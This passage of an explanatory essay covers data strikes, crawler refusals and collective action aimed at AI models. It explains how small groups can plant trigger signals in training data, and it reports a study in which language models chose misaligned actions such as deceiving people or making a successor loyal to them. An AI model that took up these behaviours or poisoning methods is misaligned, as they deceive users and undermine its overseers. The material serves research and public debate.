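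Companies can run simulations like these too, with much better data than activists have. Vincent and colleagues warn that a company could use the simulations to prepare for a strike, or to work out which groups' data it needs most and ignore everyone else. If the ignored groups were minorities, they would have even less influence.

How much the company loses depends partly on how it makes money. A site that sells advertising loses income as soon as people watch less, but a subscription service loses income only when people cancel, which strikers have chosen not to do.

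Even a large loss might not persuade a company to meet strikers' demands. If the $1 billion that Netflix reportedly gains from personalization fell in proportion to the benefit, a strike that removed 37.0 percent of the benefit would cost $370 million. A company might well change its privacy settings to avoid that loss, but it probably wouldn't give up a more valuable line of business. A strike by 0.3 percent of users would cost only about $3 million, since nearly all of the effect would be on the strikers. To give in, the company would also have to believe that the strike would continue if it refused and end if it agreed.

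In their later framework, Vincent and colleagues imagined a catalogue of results that organizers could use to find out how many strikers they needed, how much accuracy the company would lose and whether that loss was likely to change its behaviour. The simulations help with the first two, but not the third. Vincent notes in a 2022 dissertation that simulations can also show when a campaign is not worth the burden on participants.

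In a real strike, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the model had gotten worse. Vincent told MIT Technology Review that only the company really knows how much such a campaign has affected its system. The company could therefore say that a strike had made no difference, and the strikers would have little evidence to dispute this.

The effect is much easier to see when users leave. In January 2021 millions of people deleted WhatsApp and moved to competitors such as Signal and Telegram, after its owner, Facebook, announced that it would share WhatsApp data with the rest of the company. Facebook delayed the change. Those users withheld their data, but they also stopped giving WhatsApp their attention, and some probably brought their friends with them. As in the simulations, losing the users probably mattered more to the company than losing their data.

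## Withholding data from language models

In the simulations with film ratings, a strike by 30 percent of users barely changed the recommender's overall accuracy. A language model should be even harder to weaken, because it learns from trillions of words on millions of websites. Website owners have nevertheless tried since 2023 to keep their text out of training, and their efforts have mostly won them money. Owners have more control than most contributors because they can refuse a company's crawler. In experiments, removing their text barely reduced models' general knowledge and slightly reduced their medical knowledge.

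### How a website refuses a crawler

Website owners usually withhold data with robots.txt, a file that dates from the mid-1990s. Each rule names a crawler and the pages it should stay away from. To keep OpenAI's training crawler off a whole site, the owner writes "User-agent: GPTBot" on one line and "Disallow: /" on the next. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that it would follow such rules. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) that OpenAI had trained its flagship model by then.

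Developers run separate crawlers for different purposes. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training text, while ChatGPT-User fetches pages to help answer users' questions. A newspaper can therefore block GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's answers. But a fetched page may become part of a conversation that OpenAI later trains on.

A crawler can also ignore robots.txt, since the file can't block access. Owners who want a technical barrier can block a crawler's internet addresses, make visitors solve a puzzle, or set a "tarpit" that feeds the crawler endless fake pages. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, sells tools that detect and stop bots. It also announced that it would add a line to the robots.txt files it manages, stating separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing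 a service that lets owners charge crawlers for each page.

### How much text owners have closed off

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three widely used collections of training text. The study covered the roughly 4,000 sites that supplied the most text, plus 10,000 chosen at random, and used the Internet Archive to recover each site's rules month by month from 2016 to April 2024.

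In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the tokens in these collections came from sites that completely refused at least one AI organization's crawler. By April 2024 the figure was 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest sites it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and news sites changed most.

These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site that refused only OpenAI still counted. The largest sites in C4 refused OpenAI 25.9 percent of their tokens, Anthropic 13.3 percent and Google's AI crawler 9.8 percent. Many more sites objected in their terms of service, which restricted the use of 45 percent of C4, but most crawlers ignore those terms.

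Refusals have since spread. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6 percent of the million most visited websites completely blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025, as did about a quarter of the top thousand. Among news outlets, 55.4 percent of those that a media-rating site judged highly factual blocked GPTBot, compared with only 3.7 percent of those it judged least factual. Politically neutral outlets also blocked it far more often than partisan ones.

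Withholding data could change a model's built-in values in a way that few protesters would want. In FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text, the share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46 percent in 2020 to 0.26 percent in 2025, while the share from very partisan outlets grew. Blocking may not explain all of that, since the web also changed. The share of FineWeb text with high educational value rose slightly. But if careful outlets withhold their text and partisan ones don't, developers will train on a more partisan collection unless they correct the balance.

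### Which crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested crawlers on a website belonging to their university. They posted progressively stricter robots.txt rules, each for two weeks, and finally told most crawlers not to visit any page. A crawler that complied would then request only robots.txt, so the researchers measured what share of each crawler's requests went to that file.

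| Crawler | Company | Obedient requests under a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3% |

Some of the disallowed requests may have come from impostors, because any program can call itself Applebot. The test also covered only one site, in early 2025. Still, it suggests that a refusal works mainly against developers that choose to respect it, and those developers may then train on less text than competitors that don't.

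Blocking AI crawlers can also hurt the website that does it. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) found that about three quarters of the top news publishers had blocked them at some point after mid-2023. In the six weeks after blocking, their weekly visits fell by about 7 percent compared with publishers that had not blocked crawlers by then. A panel that recorded only human browsing showed a similar but less certain fall. Chatbots sent newspapers few readers at the time, so Zhao and Berman think the main cause was that chatbots mentioned those papers less often. The fall seems large for that cause, and publishers that chose to block may have been losing readers for other reasons. Some publishers that had blocked the crawlers let them back in during 2024.

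### Training without the withheld text

A model can learn from a page long after its owner blocks crawlers, because developers and archives keep old copies. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what would happen if developers stopped using those copies. They took FineWeb-Edu, the more educational part of FineWeb, and removed every page whose owner was refusing AI crawlers by January 2025, which cut the collection by 8 percent. They trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one. Each had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 100 billion tokens. For a third model, they also removed pages from 1,158 news publishers.

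| Score (percent) | Full text | Without refusing sites | Also without news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |

The averages are nearly equal, and the second model's small lead comes entirely from Winogrande, where guessing scores 50 percent. On the other nine tests, the model with the full text is ahead by only 0.3 points on average.

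Even removing all the listed news publishers made almost no difference, partly because other sites republish their articles. Fan and colleagues found that documents sharing a run of 50 words with the New York Times made up 0.354 percent of the full collection and still made up 0.267 percent of the reduced one. Most of the copied passages came from sites that, unlike the Times, had not refused the crawlers.

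Medicine was the exception. The researchers started with a model trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded the refusing sites, then trained it on 100 billion more, either including or excluding withheld medical pages. Adding these pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding withheld news or science pages brought no consistent gain. A few large publishers supply much of the reliable medical text, and fewer other sites can make up for its loss.

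These experiments probably understate how much a leading developer would lose. A model this small scores close to guessing on several of the tests, so it has little knowledge to lose. The two main models were also trained on the same number of tokens, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the mixture of text but does not measure the effect of running short of it.

Swiss researchers have since followed the same rule with much larger models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The researchers applied the refusals in place in January 2025 to web pages crawled as far back as 2013, which removed about 8 percent of their English text and 4 percent of the rest. They report that Apertus approaches the best results among models with fully public training data. They did not train a comparison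 model that included the withheld text, so it is unknown how much better Apertus would have been with it. Their work shows that developers can respect refusals retroactively, though most do not try.

### Using only openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tested a far larger withdrawal. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, using only text that was out of copyright or that its owners had licensed for anyone to use, such as government documents, old books, open research papers and Wikipedia. They trained one model on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

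On more than half of the tests, the first Comma model beat models of similar size and training that had learned from unlicensed text. It did especially well on programming and academic knowledge, but worse on everyday common sense. Personal blogs and pages about hobbies and sport seem to be useful for common sense, but few of them carry an open licence. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests.

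Qwen3 trained on at least 18 times as many tokens, so that comparison does not show that unlicensed text made the difference. But the researchers did run short of openly licensed text. To reach 2 trillion tokens, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and each further repetition improves a model less.

The collection also includes Stack Exchange posts, which its makers took from the data dumps on the Internet Archive. Volunteers who wrote under open licences therefore matter most to a developer that uses only openly licensed text, but they have already given up the right to refuse that use.

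### The fall in questions at Stack Overflow

Nobody organized the largest withdrawal of text since 2022, the fall in posts on Stack Overflow. Weekly posts there dropped by about 20,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared the site with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites, whose users had less reason to switch to ChatGPT, and attributed a 15.6 percent fall to the chatbot. A later version of that research estimated the fall at 25 percent. Not every site saw such a large fall. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4 percent in requests for information on Reddit, although another study found an 8.3 percent fall in the site's advice communities.

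Easy questions declined faster than hard ones. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. The loss of easy questions was concentrated in common topics, where models had many earlier answers to learn from. Because the total also shrank, these percentages do not show that people now ask more hard questions than before.

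Programmers' move from Stack Overflow to ChatGPT had obvious weaknesses as a data strike. They left for convenience and made no demands, and no one could have offered their return in exchange for a concession. They also kept supplying data by taking their questions to chatbots, whose developers can often train on the conversations, so the main loser was Stack Overflow.

AI developers did lose public discussions in which several experts corrected one another, which rarely happens in a chat. They have replaced these in various ways. OpenAI licensed Stack Overflow's posts in 2024, and a developer can also have a model write programs and run them to see which work. Models have become much better at programming during Stack Overflow's decline, although the decline may have left them weaker on new or unusual software, where old answers are less useful.

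### Scarce expertise and test data

In *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, Vincent uses invented numbers to show why leverage has moved toward scarce experts. With ten contributors, one person's data might raise a model's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. With 10 million, it might add 0.001 percentage points. General training resembles the second case, though training in a specialized field may be closer to the first.

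Vincent thinks the data used to test models may give experts even more power, especially in the short term. For example, a developer that sells a model to tax lawyers needs to know how often the model's advice is right. A test might contain only 500 questions. If ten lawyers were asked to write 50 each, every lawyer who refused would remove a tenth of the test. In an earlier essay for the newsletter Data Leverage, Vincent suggested that organized professionals could make it "functionally impossible to measure how well AI is doing" in their field.

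When contributors withhold data, developers can use copies they have already stored or generate synthetic data, among other options. Stored copies are the cheapest option and are enough for most general knowledge, but they are less useful for recent law or medicine. They are also less useful for tests, since a model may have seen the answers to old questions during training. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. It is much less reliable where only an experienced person can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

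AI developers also respond by paying for data. *Feeding the machine*, a news feature, reports that AI companies pay premium prices for small datasets made by experts in fields such as programming and finance. Mercor, which recruits such experts, reached a valuation of $10 billion. In the talk *State of Data* (AI Engineer, 2026), Sean Cai estimated that each laboratory spends $10 billion to $15 billion a year on annotation, but he did not make clear what the estimate covered.

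High prices for experts' time support Vincent's claim that expertise is scarce. They also suggest why that scarcity has not yet changed how models behave. Experts mostly sell their time individually, through firms that can look for someone else, and an expert who wants better terms can usually ask for more money. Ten tax lawyers who refused on principle would have to persuade nearly everyone else with the same knowledge to refuse too. That is more realistic in a tiny field or one with a strong professional body, but there is no well-known case of experts withholding test data until a developer changed a model's values.

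Withholding data might also be a bad idea in some fields. If doctors refused to test medical answers, a developer might release the model anyway, and patients would be the first to discover its mistakes. A group that cares about safety could instead offer to do the testing if the developer agrees to publish the results. That would give the developer something it needs and make a better case to the public than a refusal would.

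### What a chatbot's training setting withholds

A chatbot user who turns off training keeps future conversations out of the data used to train later models. The setting does not remove what models have already learned, and it does not cover the person's blog or forum posts.

Some of the data the setting withholds belongs to other people. A user may paste in a colleague's report, or ask about an article from a newspaper that blocks GPTBot. If the company trains on that conversation, the text enters the training data even if its owner has refused to allow it.

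Vincent recommends that users opt out of training by default, because doing so has almost no downside for them. In Vincent's view, they should agree to training only if they benefit directly or if companies become much more open about how they use the data and about restrictions such as limits on mass surveillance. This is one of the few proposals that link data to the values developers build in. But opting out is almost invisible as a protest because, as with a silent cancellation, the company never learns the reason and outsiders can't see how many people have done it.

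Withholding data would have little effect on a general model unless a very large share of users joined in. It could have a greater effect on a product that depends on data about how people work, such as a coding assistant, if most of its expert users took part. Companies that buy AI services might have the most influence here, because one contract can cover thousands of specialists.

### The settlement over pirated books

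Authors have won the largest payment. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic for using their books without permission. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. AP (2026) reported that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the more than 482,000 books covered by the time another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

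The judge overruled all 53 objections to the settlement (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). Several people have since appealed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026), so the payments are not yet entirely secure.

The lawsuit clearly caused the payment, and because the authors sued as a class, thousands of people who had never organized shared in it. The authors' power came from how Anthropic had obtained their books. It didn't depend on withholding the books, which Anthropic already had.

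For the same reason, the victory gives authors little control over future models. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could avoid the problem by acquiring books lawfully, and Anthropic now lists physical texts it has acquired among its training sources. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated files, but not the models. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* pointed out that it also set no precedent for other companies. AP's account mentions no promise about how Claude behaves, what Anthropic discloses or which uses it allows.

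### What licences require

Publishers have used their refusals to sell access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, The Times, Le Monde and several other papers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but refused others, and linked this to licensing agreements. A refusal is worth more in such a deal if the buyer's competitors also respect it, because otherwise OpenAI would be paying for something that a less scrupulous company could take for free.

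The known terms of these agreements cover access, payment and credit. For example, OpenAI agreed to credit Stack Overflow's posts in ChatGPT, and Reddit's licences bring in tens of millions of dollars a year. Credit, the term closest to transparency, helps readers check where an answer came from but gives them no information about the rest of the training data or the developer's safety tests.

No public agreement with a publisher or website sets conditions on a model's general behaviour or on its developer's safety commitments. Most of the contracts are secret, so some could contain such conditions. A newspaper might well have insisted, for example, that a chatbot not attribute invented stories to it. But outsiders would find a secret promise hard to enforce, and a developer would have good reason to announce a safety commitment that reflected well on it.

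Licences may also favour the richest developers. A university or a small company cannot easily pay dozens of publishers, and Longpre and colleagues warn that restricting web data will harm academic and non-commercial AI as well as commercial developers. The makers of Apertus lost text because they respected refusals and could not buy access. They also publish their training methods and the tools to rebuild their data, the kind of openness many critics of AI companies want.

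*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and other small producers appoint representatives to negotiate with developers together. This would give them more leverage than refusing individually, because a developer can usually do without any single website. The representatives could also make non-financial demands. But the proposal is mainly about fair terms and a fair return, and members who need the income may not want their representatives to accept less money in exchange for something like an independent safety audit.

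## Coordinated data that steers a model

In algorithmic collective action, a group changes its own data so that the developer's next model learns what the group wants it to learn. Unlike licences and collective agreements, this doesn't need the developer's consent. Small groups have succeeded at this in experiments, mostly with music recommenders and classifiers (models that sort items into categories). These groups taught a model something narrow, such as a link between an unusual symbol and a job skill. There is much less evidence that outsiders could change a chatbot's general values in this way.

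### Why a rare signal needs few people

The standard theory comes from *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a freelancing website trains a model to read résumés and label each person's skills. Some freelancers agree to add the same unusual symbol to their résumés and to claim the same skill, such as database administration. They succeed if the model then assigns that skill to any résumé with the symbol, whatever else the résumé contains.

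Let α be the group's share of all the résumés, and ξ the share of ordinary résumés that would contain the signal anyway. The probability that the signal works on a random résumé, S(α), has a guaranteed minimum:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, gives this form of the formula. The formula assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its training data. A fuller version multiplies the last term by a number between 0 and 1, which is small if the model already assigned the target label nearly as high a probability as any other label.

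For example, suppose the website has a million résumés, 1,000 freelancers join the group, and one ordinary résumé in 10,000 already contains the symbol. Then α is 0.001, ξ is 0.0001, and the signal works at least 90 percent of the time. The maximum failure rate of 10 percent is the number of outsiders whose résumés contain the symbol (about 100) divided by the number of participants (1,000). If the group instead chose a word that appears in one résumé in 100, it would need about 91,000 members for the same guarantee.

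A group can therefore be small compared with the whole dataset, as long as it outnumbers the other people who use its signal. It can choose a signal that hardly anyone else uses.

### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to assign each person up to ten IT skills, and tested it on the rest. The signal was a rarely used formatting symbol repeated throughout the text.

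When the group could change both its résumés and the skill labels attached to them, it reliably controlled the model's output with well under 0.5 percent of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. But people often can't choose their own labels, so the researchers tried a second version in which only people who already had the target skill took part and changed only their résumé text. Getting the model to add the skill to its list took about 10 percent of those people, or 1 to 5 percent of all résumés, depending on how common the skill was. The model still did not reliably rank the skill first.

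Further training made the model easier to steer because it learned rare patterns more thoroughly, so accuracy alone would not protect a developer. But nobody in the experiment was looking for the symbol. A company that noticed the same odd punctuation in a hundred résumés could remove it in minutes.

The group also has to recruit people without alerting the company, and to give them a reason to join. Hardt and colleagues describe the second problem with a simple model. Each participant gains S, the group's success rate, but gives up c to take part, while outsiders gain a fraction γ of S and give up nothing. Joining is worthwhile only if S exceeds c / (1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, the group must already succeed more than 40 percent of the time before a self-interested person would join. In the résumé example, outsiders might get nearly all the benefit, since anyone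 who heard about the symbol could paste it in later.

### Making a model ignore something

People who object to a model's values often want it to stop using some piece of information, such as a person's ethnicity. Hardt and colleagues analysed this goal too, and it is much harder to achieve. Let τ be the average amount by which the information changes the probability of a label. If the model makes the best possible use of its data, the guarantee is:

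S(α) ≥ 1 − 2 × ((1 − α) / α) × τ

If ethnicity shifts these probabilities by 5 percentage points on average, a group would need half of all users to guarantee that the model ignored ethnicity 90 percent of the time. A smaller group might succeed, since the formula gives only a minimum success rate. But the group can no longer choose a rare signal, because it has to outweigh a pattern that runs through everyone else's data.

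### Promoting a song

Fans could use the same approach to help a little-known musician. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tests this on a model that the streaming service Deezer has used to suggest songs for playlists. The researchers trained the model on 980,000 Spotify playlists after adding one new song to a small share of them. Each participating fan's playlist changed by only that song, so it remained pleasant to listen to.

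The song's position mattered a great deal, and small groups did best by putting it directly after the least popular song in each playlist. Few other playlists contain that less popular song, so the model has little other evidence about what should follow it. The table shows how often the model recommended the new song compared with the song's share of the training playlists. A score of 1 means the two were equal.

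| Share of playlists with the song | After the least popular song | At a random position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 22.8 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 16.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.2% | 10.7 | 4.3 |

At best, the song got about 25 times its share of recommendations, and 40 times as many as an average song that appeared in the same number of playlists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner give the example of an artist who earns $40 from 10,000 streams. If streams rose in proportion to recommendations, the artist would earn $1,000.

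These gains are large for one musician but tiny for the service. With 0.02 percent of playlists, the fans got their song recommended for only about one playlist in 220. The effect on other listeners was also small. Even when the group controlled more than 3 percent of playlists, fewer than 15 percent of the new song's recommendations displaced a song the listener would have wanted. Artists at every level of popularity lost recommendations, and the fans' own recommendations stayed as good as before.

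To find the least popular songs, fans would need figures for the whole service. The researchers collected public stream counts from Spotify's website. Using these counts, a group controlling 1 percent of playlists achieved over 85 percent of the effect it would have had with perfect information, and a group controlling 0.1 percent achieved about half.

The experiment shows what fans could do, but no fans carried out such a campaign, and Deezer had no chance to respond. The model also gave 80 percent of its recommendations to 10 percent of artists, and a successful campaign for one song would leave that imbalance almost unchanged. If every musician's fans tried it, they would be competing for the same recommendations.

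Both experiments assume that the company will train on the group's data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out that users often can't control this, and studies what they can do to a model already in use. DoorDash delivery drivers have tried something similar in a campaign called #DeclineNow, jointly rejecting low-paying orders so that the company's algorithm would raise their pay. They tried to influence the algorithm through their ordinary work rather than through its training data.

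### Mistakes and rival groups

Real participants misread instructions, so Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment in *Sync or Sink* with some members using the wrong symbol or putting it in the wrong place. A perfectly coordinated group contributing 0.5 percent of the résumés succeeded nearly every time, but the success rate fell below 60 percent when many members got both the symbol and the label wrong.

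A smaller, more careful group could do better than a larger one. With 20,000 training résumés, a group of 50 people who made mistakes 10 percent of the time beat a group of 100 who made them 40 percent of the time. The larger group had more correct résumés, about 60 compared with 45, but its mistakes gave the model contradictory examples. Mistakes did much less damage when members got only the symbol wrong and the label right.

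Groups can also interfere with one another. In experiments from *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), two groups that used the same signal for different labels both did much worse. Groups whose signals used different symbols sometimes interfered too, probably because the model treated the symbols as similar.

According to a formula in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), a rival with a different goal lowers a group's guaranteed success, and a larger rival lowers it more. The reduction equals the overlap between the two groups' signals multiplied by the rival's relative size. If the overlap is 5 percent, an equally large rival lowers the guarantee by 5 percentage points, and a rival ten times as large lowers it by 50.

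*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends this to real, limited datasets. Equal groups that want the same label for the same signal count as one large group. If their signals don't overlap, each group can rely only on its own members. If they use the same signal for different labels, none has any guarantee of success. In a simulation, four groups together controlled 40 percent of 500,000 records about how neighbourhoods adapt to climate change. The average guarantee of success was 97 percent when groups of similar size wanted the same label, and close to zero when they wanted different ones.

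The researchers also trained classifiers on data that two groups had edited, using artificial records and US census data. In 118 of 120 tests, the groups did at least as well as the minimum the formula predicted. But in 17 of the 60 situations, the formula was too conservative to give a useful minimum.

A developer can weaken these groups without trying to. Some companies protect privacy by limiting how much any one record can influence a model and by adding random noise during training. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) found in *Crowding Out the Noise* that this also makes it harder for a group to steer the model, because the method reduces the influence of each record the group contributes toward its shared goal. A group can compensate by recruiting more people, but that makes collective action harder to organize, even though many users would welcome the privacy protection.

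### When users improve recommendations for everyone

Steering a recommender can benefit one group without harming another. On TikTok, X and YouTube, people have urged one another to watch or like posts that they believe the algorithm is suppressing. A recommender can learn only a simplified picture of people's tastes, so it may miss posts that many of them would enjoy. Coordinated watching and liking can correct that mistake.

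Theoretical work on this situation identifies conditions under which nobody's recommendations get worse and some people's improve. The same work found effective strategies in book ratings from the website Goodreads. The platform often benefits too because its users are happier, so it has little reason to resist such a campaign, even when the participants see it as a protest. The campaign also gives users limited leverage, because it helps the company do better at something it already wanted to do.

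### Documents that implant a behaviour in a language model

Language models can also pick up narrow associations. A small number of documents can implant a specific behaviour in a model trained on a vastly larger collection. Hardt and colleagues cite a related theoretical result that a fixed number of examples is enough for simple classifiers with enough capacity to memorize them.

This fits the formula for rare signals. If almost nobody else writes about a made-up phrase, a few documents can determine what a model associates with it. Honesty, by contrast, ought to affect every conversation, and an enormous amount of other text is relevant to it, including the developer's own training examples. A group trying to make a chatbot more honest would be in much the same position as one that wanted a classifier to ignore ethnicity.

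### Text about how AIs behave

Pretraining text does seem to influence one broad trait, a model's tendency to behave badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AIs makes it more likely to behave badly itself. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model on about 550 billion tokens each. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. In one version's documents the AIs behaved well, and in the other's they deceived people, sought power or resisted control.

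The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. They based some scenarios on articles and podcasts, and wrote the artificial documents to match them. They based the rest on textbooks and wrote no matching documents, to test whether the effect would extend to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

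| Pretraining text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a very large effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains plenty of them.

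All four models then went through the same post-training on more than two million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. The differences shrank but did not disappear. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 9 percent for the model with good examples.

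The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily in a model already trained on many examples of it. In some other experiments, though, extra text about misaligned AIs caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices. An outsider who tried to influence a model this way could not be confident whether it would become more or less aligned.

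The test used small models and short questions, and a model that picks the right answer to a short question may not act on it in a long task. The post-training focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than on deception or power-seeking. A developer that trained directly against those behaviours might close more of the gap.

In the study, adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and it worked with all the warnings still in the text. Critics therefore don't need to stop writing about the dangers of AI, although the comparison between the first two models gives some support to the worry that such writing makes those dangers more likely.

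### What an outside group could change

The researchers chose what went into their models, which an outside group can't do. They used about 7.5 million documents for each set of examples. Leading developers train on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and 1 percent of 10 trillion would be roughly 136 million documents of the same length. Writing that many would take 10,000 volunteers 37 years if each wrote one a day. A smaller share might be enough, and a language model could write the documents far faster. But developers filter web text and could easily notice millions of similar stories about virtuous AIs.

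Developers also have an advantage in timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining. A developer can do this cheaply, and it reduced the model's general abilities by at most 4 percentage points on average. Outsiders can publish text but can't decide when, or whether, a model will learn from it.

After pretraining, the developer trains the model to follow principles the developer has written. The study is evidence that this training does not completely reset a model's values, but the developer makes the final changes and can test the result before release. Ordinary users helped make GPT-4o more flattering in 2025, but only because OpenAI had chosen to train on their ratings, and it withdrew the update within days.

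A group could therefore realistically hope to change how a model responds to a rare phrase, an obscure topic or a little-known song. It has very little chance of making a chatbot more cautious or truthful in general unless the developer cooperates. Even a narrow change may not last, because the developer can filter out the data before training the next model. The change wouldn't be a concession either, since the developer wouldn't have agreed to it.

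### Is covert steering legitimate?

Hardt and colleagues see these groups as people pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the company's, not as attackers. They see coordination as giving these people an influence that no individual has. Developers constantly change their models without asking users. If a company profits from people's data, it seems odd to insist that they supply it in whatever form suits the company.

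That is a reasonable defence of fans who rearrange their own playlists, but a weaker one of the freelancers in the résumé experiment. Some of them would be claiming a skill they didn't have, and an employer looking for a database administrator would get misleading results. Honest applicants, none of whom agreed to take part, could lose work to people who knew about the symbol, and most would never find out why.

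The same problem is worse with a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. A few hundred activists might believe they were correcting a bias, but everyone else would get altered answers without knowing it. Boycotters at least make their demands in public, where other users can disagree.

The methods also work equally well for people with bad aims. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that someone who controls many playlists could use their technique for private gain, and that famous artists could use it to become even more dominant. A government that wanted a chatbot to repeat its propaganda would have the same tools as a group of volunteers, plus paid staff who follow instructions carefully. Because mistakes and larger rivals both do so much damage, volunteers would probably lose a direct contest. Developers also have to defend their models against propagandists, and the filters they build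 will catch well-meaning groups too.

Steering is easiest to justify when participants use genuine data, say openly what they are doing and place little burden on others. But openness makes a campaign easier to block, so these campaigns depend most on the company's tolerance. That dependence matters less if the group has data the developer might want. Tice and colleagues have published their data, so any developer can inspect the examples of well-behaved AIs and decide whether to use them. People who want to influence how models behave could contribute to collections like this one and press developers to adopt them, and the decision to use the data would then be made openly.

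## Paid raters, labellers and invited public panels

Developers ask paid raters and labellers for their judgments and train models on them, so these workers don't have to get their data past the developer's filters, as an outside group trying to steer a model with its own data would. The workers have organized mainly over pay and treatment, and have won little so far. Developers have also invited samples of the public to help write a model's rules. These panels have changed some written principles, but only where the developer was willing.

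### Who writes the instructions

Data workers label images and text, for example by marking a comment as hateful, and compare or correct a chatbot's answers. Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a social network's rules, do similar work, often for the same contractors. The Dutch report *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (SOMO, 2026) calls this labour essential but largely precarious and invisible.

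The developer usually writes the raters' instructions and may also choose raters who already agree with it. OpenAI described both practices in unusual detail in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they ranked answers the same way its researchers did. It then told them how to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness and harm. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so the instructions left some room for personal judgment.

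Instructions can also require people to judge what they don't fully understand. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported on new guidelines at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate answers from Google's Gemini models. Raters could no longer skip a question just because it needed specialist knowledge. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

In principle, a small group of raters could covertly steer a model on questions where raters are closely divided, but not where a large majority agrees. Suppose a tenth of raters, drawn in proportion from both sides, agree always to choose a bold answer over a cautious one. If 80 percent of all raters would normally prefer the cautious answer, it still wins 72 percent of the comparisons. If only 52 percent would normally prefer it, its share falls to about 47 percent and it loses. Contractors also compare raters with one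 another, so those who often disagreed with their colleagues would risk losing the work. There is no well-known case of raters trying this.

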